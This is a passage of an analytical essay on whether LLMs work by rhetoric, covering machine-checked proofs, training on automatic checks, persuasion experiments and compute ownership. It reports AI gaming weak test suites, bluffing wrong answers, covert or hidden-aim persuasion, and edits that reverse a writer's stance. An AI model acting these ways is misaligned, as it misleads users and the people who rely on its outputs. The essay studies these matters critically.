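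Lean also requires steps that no human reader would ask for. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a short, admired proof that relies on $n^k 2^{-n}$ being less than 1. With $k = 3$ this is true from $n = 10$ onwards, but at $n = 9$ the value is about 1.4. Readers of a written proof don't object, because only large values of $n$ matter, but a Lean proof needs a separate argument for the small values.

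Proof checkers can have faults. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that Lean had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Exploiting such a bug is the closest anyone can come to persuading a proof checker, and it requires no eloquence. To guard against such bugs, people run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers.

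Test suites are much easier to fool. Suppose the income limit is £1,000 and the tests cover only incomes of £900 and £1,100. A program that pays everybody except people whose income is exactly £1,100 passes both. Passing tests is therefore good evidence only about cases like those tested.

### What the checks covered

Factoring a number can be hard, but checking the answer takes only multiplication. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, while confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes a minute. RSA-896 is also the product of two primes, but it has 270 digits. "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it with Claude, which adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. The mathematics was not new, but the engineering had to work, and no description of it could have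 made the wrong factors multiply to RSA-896.

Proofs about software cover more than tests do. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. One proof, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

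The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why some results need a proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ true-or-false variables so that a formula comes out true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", all of which must hold. There are $2^n$ possible settings, and Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method does fundamentally better than trying them all. More exactly, they proposed that for some number $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time.

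In October 2026 an OpenAI model found an algorithm that breaks this limit. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ times a constant. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant, the ratio is 0.5 when $n$ is $2^{256}$ and about 0.06 when $n$ is $2^{65536}$. It tends to zero, so for large enough $n$ it falls below any $c$ a defender of the hypothesis might choose.

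In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could hold. No test suite could distinguish it from brute force by its speed, so the claim depends entirely on the proof. OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, and the weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

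Anthropic published its own refutation at about the same time. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, and that other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. Copies of a model may share its blind spots, so their review would be weak evidence on its own. Lean checks the formal proof without relying on that review, but the claim that the printed proof makes the same argument does rely on it.

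The invariant subspace problem is about operators, rules that turn each point of a space into another point while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator keeps some line within itself. This can fail in infinite dimensions. The operator that turns the list $(x_1, x_2, \dots)$ into $(0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ keeps no line within itself, but it does keep the larger set of lists that begin with zero within itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, must keep some closed subspace within itself. A closed subspace contains the limits of its own sequences, and the zero point and the whole space don't count.

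In December 2026 Claude proved that not every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, by constructing one that has none. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the proof is five pages long. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outside auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separately written checkers and confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. The last step mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found similar operators on a wider class of spaces in the 1980s.

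The auditors also tried to make the checker accept a false theorem. They deleted the word "closed", so that the theorem said the operator keeps no subspace at all. This is false, because applying the operator repeatedly to a single point and collecting all the finite combinations of the results gives a subspace that the operator keeps. Lean rejected the proof of the altered theorem. Two preprints from 2023, by Enflo and Charles Neville, had argued that every operator on a Hilbert space keeps a closed subspace. The checked proof contradicts them, regardless of how well they are written.

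### Theorems that only look right

OpenAI released results on a much larger scale in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, on 6 October 2026. The collection contained 722 manuscripts, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", reports that 372 problems were solved or advanced, and Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in "New Math from OpenAI", says the model had attempted about 4,000. The results are therefore a selection, and the success rate was roughly 9% on problems that mathematicians had left open.

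According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code within a day because of a sign error. Writing a plus instead of a minus doesn't make the surrounding prose less fluent, so a human reader can miss an error that a checker will catch.

But Lean code in the same folder as a paper may not prove the paper's main result. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but readers who saw "Lean" beside a title could easily have assumed that it did.

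A formal statement can also look right but be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that most readers would accept, but it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will reject every attempt to prove it.

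An expert can find that mistake in a few seconds, but other mistakes could take months to find. A company called Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the file with its statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the most difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. The checker has verified the proof, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted, and a familiar name or a confident summary can influence them.

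### Proofs without readers

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days turning the known proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. At 40 lines a page, the formal version is about 2,500 times as long as Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof, though it also has to prove many results that Wiles could cite. By the same measure, the Lean files for the invariant subspace proof are only about 19 times as long as the paper.

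In November Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers have passed it. Rhetoric is the art of persuading an audience, and this proof has had no audience, so the effect of its wording on readers cannot be part of the explanation of how Claude found it.

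The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run a Lean proof through a checker, so nobody has to take a company's word for it. In practice, that depends on the size of the proof. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat code, and he could run it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who believe these theorems rely on the reputation of Lean and of those who ran it, which is ethos in the ordinary sense.

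Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts". Within days of the two refutations, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions with weaker bounds. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Arranging an argument so that a particular audience can follow it is a rhetorical skill, and here people did much of that work after the model had finished.

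### Training on automatic checks

Developers can use a checker to train a model as well as to examine its work. They give the model a problem, have it write several attempts and run the checker on each. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0. In a common version of the method, the training procedure compares each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with the average for its group of $k$ attempts:

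$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score 0.75 and the others score −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the network to make the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing ones less probable. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model already solves sometimes.

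The formula for training on raters' preferences also applies here, with the checker's verdict in place of the reward model's score. Suppose the old model writes a valid proof 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and the penalty for drifting from the old model has strength $\beta = 0.2$. Training then multiplies the odds of a valid proof by $e^5$, or about 148, so the new model writes one about 60% of the time.

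When a proof checker supplies the reward, an elegant valid proof and a clumsy valid one both earn 1, so their probabilities rise by the same factor and the elegant proof gains no advantage. An elegant proof with a sign error becomes less likely relative to both, because the checker rewards validity regardless of style. Human raters might well have preferred the flawed proof to the clumsy valid one, and training on human approval rewards whatever raters notice and like.

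The contrast is less sharp for code. A model that learns from a weak test suite may learn to pass the tests without doing the job, like the program that refuses only incomes of £1,100. One could call this knowing one's audience, though the audience here is a list of cases, and a developer can remove the advantage by adding enough of them. Leading models are probably trained with both checkers and raters, so the same network may have become good at proofs mainly through checkers while learning a reassuring manner mainly from raters.

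### Replies on behalf of rhetoric

Someone who thinks LLMs work by rhetoric could point out that Lean is a language too, and that a model writes Lean code one token at a time, just as it writes a letter. Weatherby's structuralism fits Lean surprisingly well, because `income` in the example refers to nobody's income, and each definition in a Lean library gets its meaning from other definitions. This is good support for the idea that language can work without referring to the world, but it doesn't support the rhetorical explanation, because the validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on who reads it.

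An experimenter could test how far models depend on familiar wording when they write proofs by replacing every name in a Lean library with a meaningless string. The renaming would not change which proofs the checker accepts. If a model's success rate collapsed, it had been relying on associations between words, and if the rate barely changed, it had been following the form of the arguments.

A better reply is that the model may only propose things that sound promising, while the checker ensures that the results are true by discarding what is false. Some of the evidence fits this account. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), an employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and none of the 650 ideas it tried worked. After a second prompt, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they ran 2,400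 commands. Anthropic reports that this produced a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous best figure of 41.6%.

Still, a checker can only select from the proofs it is given. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and one in ten of the plausible-sounding options at each step is right. A model that picks among them at random will write a correct proof about once in $10^{100}$ attempts, which is far too many to run. If nine in ten are right, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, which is feasible. Checking each step as the model writes it makes the search easier, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. The model must already favour steps that are both valid and useful, and saying that it writes what sounds promising doesn't explain why those steps so often turn out to be valid and useful.

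The order of events also counts against this reply. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Formalising and verifying the proof took a further 17 hours, The Next Web reports. Lean therefore confirmed an argument that the model had already produced. Some computation inside the network must have made that argument correct, as one did for Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums.

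Classical rhetoric offers another defence, because it covered more than style. Its first task was invention, or finding arguments, and commonplaces were stock patterns of argument that helped with this. Mathematicians have stock patterns too, such as assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. Reports of AI proofs often describe something similar. Scientific American says one proof "followed and combined methods humans had tried before", and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects more "hard" problems to turn out to have easy solutions that experts had stopped looking for. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck similarly says that another result used old tools, though their use in that field seemed to be new.

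This reply may well describe how a model arrives at candidates. But Aristotle's orator starts from what the audience already accepts, and some of these results overturned what experts accepted. For 27 years, complexity theorists had written papers that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a system that wrote what people in the field usually say would have kept assuming it. A prompt may have led the model to attack the hypothesis, which would explain why it tried but not why it succeeded. In the case Bubeck was discussing, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought experts had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture that the model refuted.

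The theory also risks being true only by definition. If finding any good argument counts as rhetoric, then Euclid's proofs are rhetoric, and no result could count against the theory. Aristotle used the word more narrowly. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that accepting merely probable reasoning from a mathematician is as foolish as demanding strict proofs from an orator.

The last reply is to concede that rhetoric can't account for proofs, working code and other checked results. Few people ask a chatbot to refute a conjecture, and a theory of how LLMs write letters, essays and advice would still cover a great deal. This concession is reasonable, but Weatherby's own claim is wider. The abstract published by the Center for Digital Humanities says that LLMs are spreading a new order of knowledge "from policy to science to writing". It also says that the slide from metaphor into metaphysics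 goes "unchecked by the model". The second phrase suggests that checking marks the theory's limit better than everyday use does. Rhetoric may explain a good deal about output that only readers judge, such as the refusal letter, but it explains little about why output is correct when a checker has shaped the model or examined the result.

### Guessing

At the start of Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias offers to answer any question. LLMs often behave as if they had made the same offer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The figures below for OpenAI's model come from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", and those for the other models come from Artificial Analysis (October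 2026), "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not given | 4% |

Suppose each model could answer 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 16. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

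The top two figures are good evidence for the rhetorical account. A model that can do research mathematics also gives a false answer more often than not when it lacks a fact. A reader who also lacks the fact can't easily notice the error, and can end up with the belief without knowledge that Socrates complained about.

The bottom two are harder to explain this way. All four models learnt to predict text, presumably from much the same kinds of writing, so prediction alone can't explain why one guesses nearly fifteen times as often as another. The effort settings may account for part of the gap, and developers' choices in post-training probably account for more. To decline the right questions, a model also needs some internal sign of what it knows. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found features representing how confident a model is that it knows about a person or thing. A model could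 have such features and still guess if training didn't reward using them.

Automatic checks can create a reason to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, guessing pays on average when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With no penalty for mistakes, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, as in a multiple-choice exam. With a penalty of 1, guessing helps only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, it must be more than 90% likely. So a developer who trains a model on questions with checkable answers and omits the penalty will teach it to bluff, even if no rater was ever impressed by a bluff.

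Raters could produce the same habit of guessing by preferring confident answers that they have no time to check. To find out which cause matters more, a developer could train three copies of one pretrained model, the first on raters' preferences, the second on automatic checks with no penalty for wrong answers, and the third on automatic checks with a penalty of 1. If the first copy guessed most on new questions, the rhetorical account would explain something that the exam comparison does not.

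## How far language models persuade, and on whose behalf

Training can teach a model to sound confident, but a confident answer may not persuade its reader. To test whether LLMs change people's minds, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to talk to LLMs and compared the participants' opinions before and after.

### Persuasion in paid experiments

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs instructed to win them over to a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive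 than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Telling a model about the person it was talking to increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point. That counts against Chaudhary and Penn's fear of chatbots tailored to each user, although the researchers gave the model people's attitudes and demographic details rather than personality scores. Post-training had a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, while the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in pretraining would add only 1.6 points.

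Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, puts the effect in the United States at nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. This is larger than the usual effect of video adverts, and about a third of it lasted over a month. However, Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so results might differ in a real campaign.

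*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The skilled persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and who helped to choose the issues. The best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

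| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, partly against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

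The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence over a control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. An LLM can therefore be more persuasive than a champion debater in one conversation and still have little lasting effect.

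### Eight weeks of covert argument

Outside experiments, people rarely spend a quarter of an hour letting a chatbot try to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

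Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. The covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up. Even so, the result suggests that the earlier experiments overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot make people listen to a whole argument.

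A 1-point effect could still matter to a company with many users. If a chatbot covertly moved a million users by 1 point, it would change 10,000 answers to the policy question. Open conversations that moved people by 21 points would change as many answers only if about 48,000 users, or one in twenty, agreed to have them. But the experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, while a company pushing everyone the same way would gain nothing from users who already agreed with it.

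Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but a weaker reason to rule out small effects. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier research found that campaign adverts shift vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A chatbot with an effect of that size could change the outcome of a close election, and no one could show from the result that it had.

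### What makes the models persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study compared eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen sympathetically and ask about people's experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

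The contest with human experts produced similar evidence. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, the models made about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. But the limit changed length, speed and content together, so we cannot conclude from it that the claims were responsible.

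Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, separated some of these possibilities. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, then had GPT-4 argue against it. The first of their two experiments, with 1,290 people, varied one factor at a time.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
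| None | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The shorter replies contained a third fewer claims and worked at least as well, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more that the facts answer the reasons a person has given. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, and may have missed smaller ones.

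There is less evidence that models persuade by manipulating people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had a model advise 1,035 people on everyday problems while it had hidden aims, such as selling something. Existing methods of detecting manipulation in the text did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

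These results favour Aristotle's account of persuasion over Plato's in one respect. The models persuade mostly through logos, or argument, whereas Plato's cook wins by giving pleasure. But Socrates' complaint that a speaker in court has too little time to teach a crowd fits the experiments well. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, and checking them at five minutes each would take about three hours.

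Participants could not pick out the false claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. Listeners' sense that they had learnt a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

Instructing a model to be persuasive can make it less accurate. In the 2025 study, 81% of all claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% with other strategies to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments,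 told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors may be a by-product of asking for so many claims.

Aristotle also thought that the truth is practically always easier to prove. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies, presumably because they had little accurate material to use.

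So Aristotle's optimism depends on the speaker being honest, and the audience can't be relied on to enforce that. A speaker can also mislead with accurate statements. For example, the benefit office's chatbot might correctly tell a claimant that only one review in ten succeeds, without mentioning that most successful reviews involve one-off payments like hers.

### Edits that change a writer's meaning

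People also use LLMs to express opinions they already hold, and the models can alter those opinions in writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an LLM. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. However, participants decided how much to use the LLM, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

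Their second test avoids this problem. Eighty-six students had written essays for or against self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three LLMs and compared their revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes in various directions, while the LLMs made larger changes in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. When asked for a grammar edit, a version of Claude changed one student's claim that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", reversing the student's point.

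The researchers measured these shifts by converting each essay into a point in a high-dimensional space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Style also affects where a text lies, so part of the common direction may be the models' habitual phrasing. Phrasing can't explain the reversed sentence, but that is one example. The study would be more convincing if readers had judged the stance each essay took without knowing which version was which.

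Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. These reviews gave scores one point higher on average than the others, and they focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce the work. The use of a model may not account for the whole difference in scores, because reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be more lenient anyway.

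Nobody seems to have wanted this. The student asked for better grammar, and there is no sign that Anthropic wanted essays to favour self-driving cars. The models influenced what the writers appeared to think without persuading them of anything. A claimant who had an LLM polish her appeal could lose out in the same way if it changed "your decision is wrong" to "I would welcome some clarification".

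### Who chooses the direction

An orator for hire may be able to win any case and still have little power, because the client picks the cause. The experiments measure this ability to persuade. Power over opinion also requires choosing which view to promote, reaching the audience, and facing no equally able opponent. The pro-Trump and pro-Harris models in Lin and colleagues' experiment both persuaded people, so two campaigns using them on the same number of voters would partly cancel each other out.

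The organisation that deploys a model usually has the most direct control over it. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that American campaigns used LLMs to exchange text messages with voters before the 2026 midterm elections. The campaigns supplied approved material and told the models how to engage people. Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning in West Virginia, dislikes AI but used it to try to reach more voters than his volunteers could. Cheap persuasion can help outsiders like Parsi, but a rich opponent can buy the same service and more phone numbers.

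The choice of supplier may also matter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models outperformed standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. This difference in ability doesn't show that either developer was promoting a cause.

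Developers can also control which causes their models will argue for. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Few people would object to that, but a developer could also make its model refuse to criticise a particular industry. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that this would give the supplier power even if every campaign had the same access. Open-weight models limit this control. The 2025 study took an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and used a second network to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. This made Llama at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

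There is much less evidence that developers have steered public opinion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models told to argue for a side shifted people's opinions, while models that discussed an issue in their usual way had no detectable effect. That second estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said they would care about. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite other work in which ordinary conversations did shift political views, so the matter isn't settled. No one has shown that Grok's remarks about "white genocide" changed any reader's mind.

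Users who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can choose a different one or stop reading. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosure reduces persuasion on 60 British policy issues, chosen because models had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, reduced its effect on every issue. A simple label had little effect. This may explain why the warning in *Just the Facts* made no clear difference, since it disclosed the AI's goal but not its instructions.

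This ability can also serve the person being persuaded. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, with 903 people, a conversation with GPT-5.2 reduced belief in the chosen conspiracy theory by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a conversation about something else. Of those who had thought the theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking the opposite. A single message answering the person's own reasons reduced belief about four-fifths as much as a conversation did. The researchers chose which way to persuade people. But in the first experiment, people who were told this in advance changed their minds almost as much as those who weren't, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on hiding the aim.

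This kind of correction could give the claimant more power over the benefit office. If she believes that nobody above the income limit can qualify, a chatbot run by the tenants' charity could show her the exception for one-off payments and help her appeal. The office's own chatbot could do the same, but only if the office had given it information about the exception and permission to share it.

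## Have language models centralised power or been used to justify it?

A benefit office and a tenants' charity can both use an LLM, so the technology alone doesn't determine which becomes more powerful. Critics who think LLMs mainly centralise and justify power are making a claim about what has happened overall, and each part of that claim needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
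|---|---|---|
| A few firms control the computers and the best models | Their share grows, and nobody else can get a comparable model | Many organisations run comparable models on their own machines |
| A few people control those firms | Insiders can outvote everyone else | Outsiders can block decisions or remove the leaders |
| Employers and officials gain control over workers and citizens | Pay or successful appeals fall where LLMs arrive, but not in similar places without them | They fall equally everywhere, or rise where LLMs arrive |
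| Institutions use AI to justify decisions | Officials cite a model, and nobody has to defend the decision | A named person defends the decision and can change it |

### Who owns the computers

Developers train and run LLMs on specialised chips, most of which belong to a few companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

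Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, but they could still have gained chips. If total capacity tripled over the period, from 100 units to 300, the five companies would have gone from 63 units to 213, and all other owners from 37 to 87. A university among those other owners could do more than before, but it would find it harder to outbid Google for chips or staff.

The 71% also includes chips not used for chatbots. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta also use AI chips to recommend content and adverts, and that nobody outside these companies knows how they divide their capacity between uses. The capacity that the leading developers use is a better guide to LLMs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

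| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

No developer in the table dominates the others, and the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too uncertain to show which was ahead. But Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. An owner that competes with its customer could raise prices or decline to renew a contract. However, OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers with almost no chips of their own, so owning chips alone doesn't decide who builds the best models.

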